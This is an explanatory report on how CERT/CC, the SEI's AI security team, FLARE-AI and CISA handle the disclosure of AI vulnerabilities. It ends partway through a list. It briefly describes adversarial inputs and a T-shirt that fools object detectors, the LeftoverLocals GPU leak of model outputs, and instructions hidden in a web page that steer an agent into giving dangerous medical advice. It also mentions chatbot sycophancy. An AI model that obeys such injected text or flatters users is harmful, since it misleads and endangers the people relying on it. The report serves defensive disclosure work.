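# The CERT Division's AI security work and its ties to the SEI's AI Division, CISA, FIRST and the US AI Safety Institute

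## What the CERT Coordination Center does, shown on one AI-related case

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a team of security analysts at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. People can report software flaws to the team, whose analysts identify the companies with affected products and press for fixes before the details become public. The team dates from 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. It now receives reports of flaws in AI systems too. In November 2023, the university announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, which directed people who found AI flaws to the web form that CERT/CC already used for other software.

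Four other bodies are involved in this AI work. The AI Division of the SEI, CERT/CC's parent institute, does research on AI engineering. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian networks and funds some of CERT/CC's work. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international membership association for such teams. Carnegie Mellon joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium of more than 200 organisations in 2024. The institute, a unit of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

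### Who runs the centre

CERT/CC is part of the CERT Division, the cybersecurity arm of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The SEI is a research centre that Carnegie Mellon runs under contract to the US Department of Defense.

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a protocol for disclosure cases with many parties. The cover bears the CERT Division's name and an SEI report number, Carnegie Mellon holds the copyright, and Householder thanks colleagues at CERT/CC. Householder credits CISA with the funding, which reached the SEI under the Defense Department's contract. Another department can therefore pay for CERT/CC's work through that contract.

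Public announcements tend to name the larger organization and omit the units inside it. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* credited the university in its headline and the SEI in its text for helping to build FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI. The research paper on the system, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), lists the two people involved, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Strom, as staff of CERT at the SEI. They are its only authors with a Carnegie Mellon affiliation.

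The SEI is a federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the US government's purchasing rules, reserves this status for institutions that meet a special long-term research need which an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. An FFRDC also gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary. The analysts who open a vulnerability report are university staff, not government officials. However, a Defense Department sponsoring agreement sets their institute's mission and scope, according to the SEI's *Work with Us*, and the Air Force administers the contract.

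The Defense Department renewed that contract for five years in June 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. The official notice, which appeared in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, gives a ceiling of $1,500,941,451 and an end date of 30 June 2030. The Air Force negotiated only with Carnegie Mellon, without competing bidders. The ceiling limits future orders and is a poor guide to what the SEI will receive, since the Air Force committed only $416,000 at signing. The 2020 renewal had a higher ceiling of $2.7 billion over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. An Air Force source, Collins's *Strategic Services’ branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, describes the 2025 renewal as a ten-year one, but the end date in the notice supports five.

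### From a report to a public note

CERT/CC's core practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which someone who knows about a flaw tells the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product, and gives the vendor time to fix it before publication. Early publicity can help attackers while users have no defence, but users who are never told about a flaw cannot protect themselves against it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which CERT/CC keeps revising online, reduces the process to two questions: everyone who knows about the flaw must keep asking what they should do about it and who else needs to know.

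In the simplest case, the finder and the vendor settle this between themselves. CERT/CC looks for cases where that has failed or is likely to fail. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, typical reasons to step in are a vendor that has not replied for about two weeks, a flaw that affects several vendors, a risk of national or worldwide damage, or a reporter who wants to stay anonymous.

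A case begins when the reporter fills in the web form. Analysts check that the information is correct and decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC warns that it may turn away valid reports because the flaw is minor or the team is short of time. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the vendor, looks for "downstream" vendors, which build the faulty component into their own products, and sets a publication date.

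By default that date is 45 days away, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC announced the rule in October 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, but that finders who see no prospect of publication often release the details themselves to pressure the vendor into acting. Analysts can shorten the period if attackers are already using the flaw and lengthen it if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

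The private work then takes place in VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform for handling cases. Each case has one shared discussion that all its participants can read, so analysts no longer have to relay every message between companies. Vendors can message CERT/CC privately there, but not each other. Each vendor can record whether its products have the flaw and add a statement, and both become public with the final note. A vendor needs an account to see the report or take part.

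Before publication, the flaw needs an identifier that everyone can use. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public numbering system for such flaws; the non-profit MITRE runs it and CISA sponsors it. Some vendors are authorized to issue CVE numbers for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let them. It issues the number itself when no affected vendor is authorized, when a vendor declines, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear which one should issue it.

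CERT/CC usually shows the reporter and the vendor a draft of its public advisory, called a vulnerability note, one or two weeks before the publication date. It often publishes the note on the same day as they publish their own advisories. The CVE record follows, then an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as a severity score.

A recent example is CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), about tools that mishandle alternative spellings of file names. It lists four CVE numbers and, for each vendor, a status and the date CERT/CC notified it. The maintainers of Apache Commons did not accept that the report described a vulnerability in their software, and CERT/CC published their objection. Apple learned of the problem on 20 May 2026, and CERT/CC published the note 180 days later, on 16 November. This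 suggests that 45 days may be little more than a starting point for negotiation when a case involves many vendors.

Under these rules, CERT/CC cannot order a company to write a patch. Its leverage is the publication date, which it does not fully control. A reporter who submits a case accepts CERT/CC's final decision on what appears on CERT/CC's website but can publish elsewhere at any time.

### LeftoverLocals

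In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, found that some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, let one program read data left behind by another. On an affected machine, one user's program could read enough of this data to reconstruct a language model's answer to another user. Sorensen and colleagues called the flaw LeftoverLocals. At least seven companies made GPUs that might have it, so it was an obvious case for a coordinator.

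Trail of Bits, which discovered the flaw, gives a timeline of the disclosure in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). It sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC acknowledged the report, began contacting vendors and arranging a CVE number, and set a provisional publication date of 11 December, which was already about twice the usual period. AMD replied on 14 September and Qualcomm on the 15th. On 22 September the case report went to the Khronos Group, the industry body behind several of the programming standards for GPUs, and Khronos put the researchers in touch with people at various affected vendors. Trail of Bits discloses that Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019. NVIDIA confirmed on 29 September that its devices did not have the flaw.

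The group grew to include Google, Microsoft and other software companies. In November some vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits postponed publication to 16 January 2024. Publication went ahead that day, 130 days after the first report, with the fixes at very different stages.

| Vendor | Position at publication, according to Trail of Bits |
|---|---|
| AMD | Devices still affected; the company was looking into mitigations |
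| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still appeared to have the flaw on 10 January |
| Qualcomm | A firmware patch for some devices; others possibly still affected |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, as Google reported on 14 January; a fix had gone to customers in December |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Both confirmed that their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No reply; Trail of Bits did not see the flaw in its own test |

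CERT/CC published its note, *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, on the same day under the number CVE-2023-4969. The overview names AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Most of the advice is to install vendors' updates, which was of limited use to owners of devices that had no update yet. CERT/CC expected a full solution to require joint work by hardware makers, software library developers, programmers and standards bodies. Analysts Ben Koo and Vijay Sarvepalli wrote the note, and Trail of Bits thanks them for organising the disclosure.

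CERT/CC opened the channel to the vendors and started the work on a shared CVE number and a common date. It could not force them to respond. Trail of Bits reports that it tried several times to reach Apple through CERT/CC and got a first response on 13 January, three days before publication. We can't tell from one case how the vendors would have behaved without a coordinator, but a lone researcher would have had to run at least seven conversations at once and keep them secret for four months.

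### Where AI strains the process

LeftoverLocals was an AI case because of the data that leaked. The flaw itself was in GPUs and their software. An analyst can look up the makers of those products, and the makers can issue a patch. It is much less certain that other AI flaws can be traced to a maker who can patch them.

The hardest example in CERT/CC's guide concerns gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, warning that an attacker can mislead classifiers trained this way with specially altered inputs. It was unclear whom CERT/CC should contact about the flaw. The mathematicians who described the method do not run the affected products and could not fix them by publishing another paper. The developers who use the method could act, but CERT/CC had no list of them and often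 could not tell whether a given product contained such a model. CERT/CC concludes in the guide that the usual approach, which assumes the vendor is best placed to fix the flaw, may not suit some problems in AI. That seems right, and the difficulty continues beyond the first contact, because without a known vendor there is nobody to invite into VINCE or to negotiate a disclosure date with.

Shared models cause a different problem, in which vendors exist but do not hear of the flaw. One weakness can affect many AI systems at once, and Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default. The finder has to notify each developer separately, often through forms that ask for different things. They based their findings on a comparison of 12 reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations in mid-2025. They also found that many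 AI researchers did not know about developers' own reporting channels, and that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to have heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a remedy modelled on cybersecurity, in which coordination centres would label each report and a company could subscribe to the labels for its own models.

This is close to what CERT/CC did for the GPU makers, and FLARE-AI now connects to VINCE so that CERT/CC can do the same for AI developers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports that come through this connection and, if they see good reason, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The paper's case for using CERT/CC this way is sensible but not disinterested, since two CERT staff co-wrote the paper.

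CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that allows a breach of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for a wider class that also includes breaches of safety policies and other undesirable effects, and they list CERT/CC's form as covering only vulnerabilities. A chatbot that leaks a customer's files fits CERT/CC's definition whatever the cause inside the model, but dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may well fall outside it.

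Finally, there may be no patch to wait for. Secrecy makes sense if a fix will be ready when it ends; otherwise it mostly delays users in taking precautions. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that disclosure was aimed mainly at vendors and should do more to inform users of machine-learning systems. CERT/CC's rules allow this, because it can publish without a patch and can shorten or extend the 45 days. How much it can usefully tell users depends on how well its analysts understand the model, so it needs people who know both AI and disclosure.

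## The SEI's AI Division and the AI Security Incident Response Team

The SEI's AI specialists and disclosure specialists work in separate divisions. The AI Division researches AI engineering, meaning how to build and run dependable AI systems. The SEI leads a National AI Engineering Initiative, and Carnegie Mellon University says this work aims to develop practices for systems that are robust, secure, scalable and human-centred. The division's Secure AI Lab works on the security of AI systems.

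CERT usually learns of a flaw later, after someone has found it in a product. Suppose a camera system fails to detect people who wear a certain pattern. An AI engineer would try to build a detector that the pattern does not fool, while a CERT/CC analyst would try to find out which products contain the faulty detector, who makes them and what their users can do until it is fixed.

CERT also does AI research, so its work overlaps with the AI Division's, and an AI expert at the SEI may work for either. The SEI's job advertisement *AI Security Software Engineer* describes a CERT team that designs large AI security experiments and does red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

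### CVE numbers for machine learning

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues asked what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Much everyday security work depends on these numbers. Scanners identify the software on a machine and look up the CVE numbers that apply to it, and the US National Vulnerability Database only accepts entries that have one. When federal rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in that database.

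The CVE system already covered ordinary bugs in machine-learning software. For example, a memory error in the TensorFlow library is numbered CVE-2018-10055. Spring and colleagues were interested in two less familiar candidates, the algorithm that trains a model and the trained model itself.

For the algorithm, Spring and colleagues used CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, VU#425163, which has no CVE number. They first tried to score its severity on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 based on the reasonable worst case. An attacker could act over a network, with no special access and no help from a user. The damage could also spread beyond the model, for example by causing a crash if the model was steering a car. The score came out at 10.0, even with no loss of confidential data. They suspected that CVSS was at fault, because people use an algorithm in so many settings that nobody can say what a reasonable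 worst case is.

They then applied the rules for assigning CVE numbers. If programmers can use a shared technique safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own number; if no safe way exists, the technique gets a single number. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate fractions, can cause security bugs, but programmers know how to avoid them. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so under a strict reading of the rules, VU#425163 qualified for one CVE number covering every system trained that way.

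When the team discussed this with CERT/CC's analysts, several people disagreed and preferred to call the problem a category of weakness, of which particular vulnerabilities are examples. Nobody owns gradient descent, and attackers cannot feed input to every model trained with it. Many organisations also require staff to fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly, but staff would have had nothing to install, because the only known remedy was to put layers of protection around the model.

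Trained models are easier to assign CVE numbers to, since they have versions and can stay in use for years. The test case was a printed T-shirt, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors. An owner who knows the model and the attack can take specific precautions. A site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. However, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have carried an unresolved CVE number. Researchers might have stopped sharing models to avoid the stigma.

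Spring and colleagues were less worried about volume, since they expected at most several hundred extra numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 issued in 2019. They were more certain of a conflict with coordinated disclosure, because researchers who attack AI models tended to publish their results without warning anyone.

After the exercise, they made no strong recommendation either way. They judged many of the changes hard but worthwhile, mostly because a shared number might get AI researchers and security staff talking to each other. That is a modest benefit to weigh against alarms that owners cannot act on. Their analysis seems to support numbering models more than numbering algorithms, because numbering models at least produces advice that someone can follow.

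The paper does not clearly show a tie between the two divisions. Its byline lists Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder under CERT/CC but April Galyardt and Nathan VanHoudnos only under the SEI, so it does not connect the work to the AI Division. The collaboration itself was established, since VanHoudnos had already co-written the gradient descent note with Householder and Spring. The funding does not clarify the tie either. The paper credits the Defense Department, while the slides that Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) presented the following April credit the Department of Homeland Security, under the same contract number.

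### How the SEI set up AISIRT

Spring and colleagues had suggested a response team dedicated to open-source machine learning, like the specialist teams for industrial control systems. Three years later, the SEI set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which had a wider scope. It began partial operations in August 2023 and was fully operational in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The SEI announced the team on 28 November.

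The team has four components: an incident response element, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a "situational awareness" service for following developments in AI security. The team's definition of an AI vulnerability covers traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning (attacks that manipulate a model through its data or inputs), and flaws that allow combined attacks on software and AI. The gradient descent problem would fall within this definition, whatever its status under the CVE rules.

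Accounts of the team's scope differ. Infosecurity Magazine reported a focus on systems that defence and national security organisations use or are interested in. In its announcement, the university included everything from commercial and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure, which it called most important. Greg Touhill, the director of the CERT Division, said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that reports came from government, industry and consumers. Most likely, anyone can report a flaw, and the interests of the SEI's government sponsors shape the team's research.

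Lauren McIlvenny, the SEI's technical director of threat analysis, leads AISIRT. The announcement says only that the SEI leads the team, which draws on experts from across the university. But Touhill says he and his colleagues formed AISIRT, McIlvenny works for CERT, and the team receives reports through CERT/CC's form. These details suggest that the team is part of the CERT Division.

The AI Division's contribution is much harder to show. AISIRT's plan calls for AI practitioners alongside network engineers and threat researchers, with specialists from the university and its partners as needed. The announcement also mentions AI experts at the SEI. Neither account names the AI Division, and CERT recruits its own AI security staff. Touhill said that colleagues across the SEI work with standards bodies regardless of division, but that doesn't show that the AI Division helps with AISIRT's cases.

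Touhill also did not say how many cases there were. In the interview he described "numerous reports" of attacks on supply chains and algorithms, of defects in hardware and software, and of scans by people trying to learn how AI systems were built. All the reports were under embargo at the time. The one large figure he gave, more than 3,900 companies, is the size of CERT's information-sharing network and is little help in estimating AISIRT's workload.

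### Lessons from the first cases

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The table adds an example to each, drawn from Touhill's interview, the 2020 paper and other cases.

| Lesson | Example |
|---|---|
| AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities | The TensorFlow memory error was a familiar kind of coding mistake |
| They occur throughout the system | LeftoverLocals was in graphics processors; Spring and colleagues also describe tampering with benchmark data so that an owner pays for needless retraining |
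| Security processes are mature but should keep evolving for AI | AISIRT uses CERT/CC's existing report form, but McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change |
| AI systems differ from traditional IT | A model that keeps learning may never return to the state in which it failed, as Touhill told Federal News Network |
| Complexity makes diagnosis harder | With several programming languages and cloud providers involved, Touhill found it very hard to tell an attack from a defect |
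| Tools for finding vulnerabilities are not good enough yet | A scanner can read the version of a web server, but vendors rarely reveal which algorithm trained their model |
| AI developers need training in secure development | Touhill blamed some reported problems on developers who neglected established software practices in a race to market |
| Red teaming during development can find serious weaknesses early | Testers could try the T-shirt pattern on a detector before a customer installs it |

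Touhill thinks AI and other software are much more alike than different, and that the main difference is usually scale. Some of CERT/CC's experience supports this. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, from a study in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC later recognised that many of them also apply to AI.

But failures that nobody can reproduce pose a problem beyond scale. CERT/CC checks a report before it takes a case, which is hard if the analyst cannot reproduce the failure. A vendor would also struggle to show that a fix worked.

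CERT/CC also wrote a white paper on its disclosure work, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (August 2024). That March, Householder had opened a ticket, *CVD for AI/ML* (2024), asking that CERT/CC's guidance cover AI and build on the 2020 paper. He later proposed moving the white paper's content into the guidance. Longpre and colleagues cite the white paper as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities as part of their normal work, but they add that the AI field makes too little use of those coordinators.

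### From FLARE-AI to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on how outsiders should evaluate AI systems. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton led the workshop, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. McIlvenny spoke there and co-wrote the 2025 paper that followed, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Participants wanted standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. One proposal was a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, called brilliant. FLARE-AI is less ambitious, since Longpre and colleagues designed it to connect existing reporting networks, not replace them.

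Researchers can use the FLARE-AI form to report flaws such as a prompt that makes several companies' chatbots reveal private data. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The further questions depend on the other two answers. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

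FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and by default keeps no copy. The researcher can download the file and send it personally, or choose recipients from a list that FLARE-AI has narrowed by product and type of flaw. If the researcher chooses CERT/CC, FLARE-AI can convert the report to CERT/CC's format and submit it through VINCE for CERT/CC and AISIRT to review. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that the SEI can then issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes, so that companies that build on the faulty model also learn of the problem.

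Some of this was still a plan at the launch. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called the system a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The university says VINCE is connected, but McIlvenny described the benefits in the future tense. It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to later research.

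CERT/CC's form has 13 compulsory fields, more than twice as many as FLARE-AI's. A reporter who fills in only FLARE-AI's compulsory fields may therefore give analysts too little to work with, and answering their follow-up questions could take up the time saved at the start. VINCE may also be the wrong place to report for those who want CISA to act. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to take all its vulnerability reports through its own new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026.

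Outside researchers did most of the work on FLARE-AI. Its four lead authors came from MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and the AI company Hugging Face. Gregory Strom, an SEI software engineer, did the back-end work that links the system to VINCE. That link turns a report into a disclosure case. McIlvenny advised the team on adapting security practice to AI, and the university calls Strom an adviser too. Two of the experts the team consulted also came from CERT/CC. These contributions came from CERT, and the paper's list of affiliations does not include the AI Division.

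### "Vulnerability" or "flaw"

AISIRT's first lesson, that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, implies that established security practice should handle most of the problem. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, argues instead that the particular difficulties of machine-learning models call for a specialised process. The paper admires how the security field discloses vulnerabilities and wants something similar for AI, but its proposed process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, extends beyond security.

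One reason is that a single working attack is usually enough to prove a software vulnerability, while one biased answer proves little about a model. Someone has to establish how often the model gives biased answers and whether that rate is acceptable for its purpose. Organisers tried a process of this kind at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Participants received a description of the model's intended use, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues regard the trial as proof that structured outside evaluation can work at scale. CERT/CC has no equivalent panel, and in the Apache dispute it published both views.

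The 2020 paper from CERT/CC and the SEI supports part of this argument. Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate might serve as its security policy, so an attacker who pushes errors above that rate would have exploited a vulnerability. They also warned that security analysts find such statistical policies hard to reason about. They left fairness, equity and stability out of their study because people do not usually treat them as security questions.

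So the lesson applies to the failures that AISIRT counts as vulnerabilities but doesn't cover many others. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers whom the FLARE-AI team consulted pointed out that it can look minor in one conversation and become severe across a society. It may involve no attacker or stolen data. CERT/CC could tell the developer about it, but a CVE number and a 45-day deadline would add little.

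A wider process has its own drawback, because someone must decide how an AI system ought to behave. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves such choices and that others may dispute theirs. Security analysts have no special authority on whether a chatbot is too agreeable, and it would be unwise to let them decide just because they already have a reporting form.

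FLARE-AI offers a practical compromise by accepting flaws of every kind, then sending security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC and harms that have already happened to incident databases. One of its lead authors, Avijit Ghosh, also co-wrote the argument for flaw disclosure. NIST, the US standards agency, plans a similar division. *AI Incident Management* proposes one workstream for cyberattacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

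This arrangement lets CERT/CC keep its narrower definition, but leaves open whether the usual process works for everything that definition covers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that AI security needs specialised reporting, partly because it can be unclear who owns a vulnerability, and that AI agents will increase the need. CERT/CC faced this ownership problem with gradient descent, and a better reporting form would not have identified a responsible vendor.

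Some reports will also belong in both categories. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent that reads them gives a patient dangerous advice, the case involves both a security breach and a medical harm. FLARE-AI lets the reporter send it to CERT/CC and an incident database at once, but the developer may need two fixes, one to block such instructions and another to make the agent's medical advice safer.

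## CISA: funding, AI guidance and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

CERT/CC's VINCE platform, which takes reports from FLARE-AI and from CERT/CC's own form, has the words "Sponsored by CISA" at the end of its welcome page. CISA also sponsors the CVE programme and publishes guidance on AI security. Since the summer of 2026, it has helped to run a national clearinghouse for flaws that people find with AI.

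### What CISA pays for

CISA supports both the platform and research, including the Vultron protocol. Federal News Network reported that the SEI's work on AI threats had sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments, but did not say whether CISA was one of them.

These sources name sponsors but give no sums. A limited search of public records found neither a separate contract between CISA and the SEI nor an annual funding figure, though either may exist. CISA's other payments may come through the Defense Department's contract, as its money for Vultron did. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, a centre like the SEI can work for agencies other than its sponsor only under limited legal authorities, and only if private companies cannot do the work.

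CERT/CC also depends on CISA indirectly, because its notes use CVE numbers and it issues some of them. TechTarget reported that in April 2025 CISA seemed ready to let MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme expire, then temporarily extended it. A proposal before Congress would give the programme a formal basis, but officials warned against rules that could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Depending on its terms, a law could make another near-lapse less likely.

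### Two teams on one platform

CISA runs its own disclosure programme, and some of its caseworkers are at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides from the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group for electric-vehicle charging, describes the laboratory's process. Analysts there collect flaws from direct reports, public sources and CISA's analysis. They check that each flaw is new, open a case and put the researcher in touch with the vendor, preferably through VINCE. They ask the vendor to confirm the flaw, and a laboratory can assess its technical impact if necessary.

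This work largely overlaps with CERT/CC's. The reports CERT/CC prioritizes include those that affect safety, critical infrastructure or sectors new to disclosure, according to its *Vulnerability Notes Database*. Either team could take an interest in a flaw in a network of car chargers, and no public rule was found that assigns such a flaw to one of them.

CISA's team and CERT/CC are easy to confuse because they share a platform, VINCE. The Idaho slides describe VINCE as CISA's dedicated platform, while K&L Gates says CERT/CC built and operates it and has used it in place of email since 2020. Both descriptions are understandable, since CISA's programme relies on a tool that CERT/CC runs. CISA plans to move to VINCE-NT in November 2026, which would end the clearest everyday link between the two teams, at least for receiving reports. It is unclear how the move would affect CISA's sponsorship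 of the original VINCE.

### Cuts on both sides

CISA lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirements, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the president's budget request for 2027 would cut $386 million and another 867 positions, some already vacant. The part of CISA that handles vulnerability management, threat hunting and capacity building would lose $15.2 million if Congress agreed.

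CISA was also losing its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, after nearly six years, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. A month earlier, CISA had stopped publishing its weekly vulnerability roundups. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, linked the decision to the large volume of AI-generated bug reports and CISA's wish to help companies sort through them.

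Carnegie Mellon has laid off 75 people at the SEI, a tenth of the institute's staff. The university's vice president for research attributed the cuts to the SEI's unusual finances as an FFRDC and to shifting federal priorities, according to Higher Ed Dive. A spokeswoman told TribLive that the cuts covered a variety of roles across the institute, but did not say how they would affect its operations. No public record found for this report shows whether CERT/CC lost analysts or CISA funding. It is also unclear whether CISA's budget contributed to the layoffs.

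### CISA's guidance on AI

In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. Two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident, helped shape the playbook. The first took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The second, about an AI incident in financial services, took place that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

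In the playbook, CISA asks companies to voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them, such as how they discovered the problem and which systems it affects. In return, CISA offers coordination and government support, and points to the legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When its conditions are met, that law shields companies from some lawsuits and exempts what they share from disclosure under public-records laws.

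This service differs from CERT/CC's process, which starts with a flaw and a vendor who might fix it. A company might tell JCDC about an attack so that other companies can defend themselves, even if no product needs a patch.

Two later guides focus on preventing harm. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), by CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from three other countries, advises organisations to track where training data comes from and use digital signatures to detect tampering. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) covers AI that helps run physical equipment, such as power plants, and recommends human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail. These measures may be more useful than a reporting address when a flaw has no patch.

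CISA's July 2026 guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, is for the people inside a company who receive and handle reports. It says that expectations differ for open-source maintainers. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who co-wrote two international standards in the field, objects that the guide leaves out the standard for investigating and fixing a flaw after the report arrives. She makes this criticism in *Gold Eagle*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. It seems a fair complaint, because a company can have a good system for receiving reports but nobody to act on them.

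None of these three joint guides lists the SEI or CERT/CC as an author. The July guide lists JPCERT/CC, which is Japan's coordination centre and a separate organisation from CERT/CC.

CERT/CC and CISA both use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization to decide which flaws are urgent, as K&L Gates notes. An analyst answers questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, and reaches a decision instead of a score. This avoids some of the problems that Spring and colleagues found with CVSS scores. CISA has also issued a directive that encourages federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in order of demonstrable risk, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The shared method does not prove that CERT/CC contributed to the directive.

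### More reports than people can check

Setting priorities matters more now that AI finds flaws faster than people can confirm them. On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the problem, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. About half of those who answered a poll worked on receiving and checking reports. Most participants described a large rise in the number of reports, and some said it had grown tenfold or more.

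Participants complained of duplicates, invented evidence and ordinary bugs presented as security flaws. Bad reports used to be easy to spot, but many are now long and well written, so an analyst has to test the claim before rejecting it. Participants also saved some work by using AI to draft CVE records, reproduce flaws, translate messages and find the right person to contact, but many teams still had backlogs and exhaustion. The organisers treated the poll as a trial run, and people with large backlogs may have been the most likely to attend, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

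Daniel Larson of CISA described the problems facing organisations that assign CVE numbers when nobody else is responsible. They may have to make decisions with incomplete technical information. They rely on suppliers to confirm flaws, but an overloaded supplier may not do so before the disclosure date. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other software, where it is unclear who should assign the number.

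No CERT/CC speaker appears in the forum's notes, but CERT/CC analysts probably face similar problems. They also ask vendors to check reports before a deadline, and when a project has been abandoned, they have no obvious vendor to contact, as was the case with gradient descent.

Some speakers thought the alarm was excessive. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security pointed out that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list may only mean that people are documenting more of the flaws that already existed. Only a small fraction of flaws ever need urgent action. Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards found signs of recent growth in published CVE records, but stressed that a discovery becomes a record only after human review. These points are reassuring about the danger to users, but coordinators still have to examine each report before they know whether it needs urgent action.

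### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government's answer to the flood is a clearinghouse, a central point that collects reports, removes duplicates and passes on the ones that matter. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks:

- coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that participants do not duplicate each other's work
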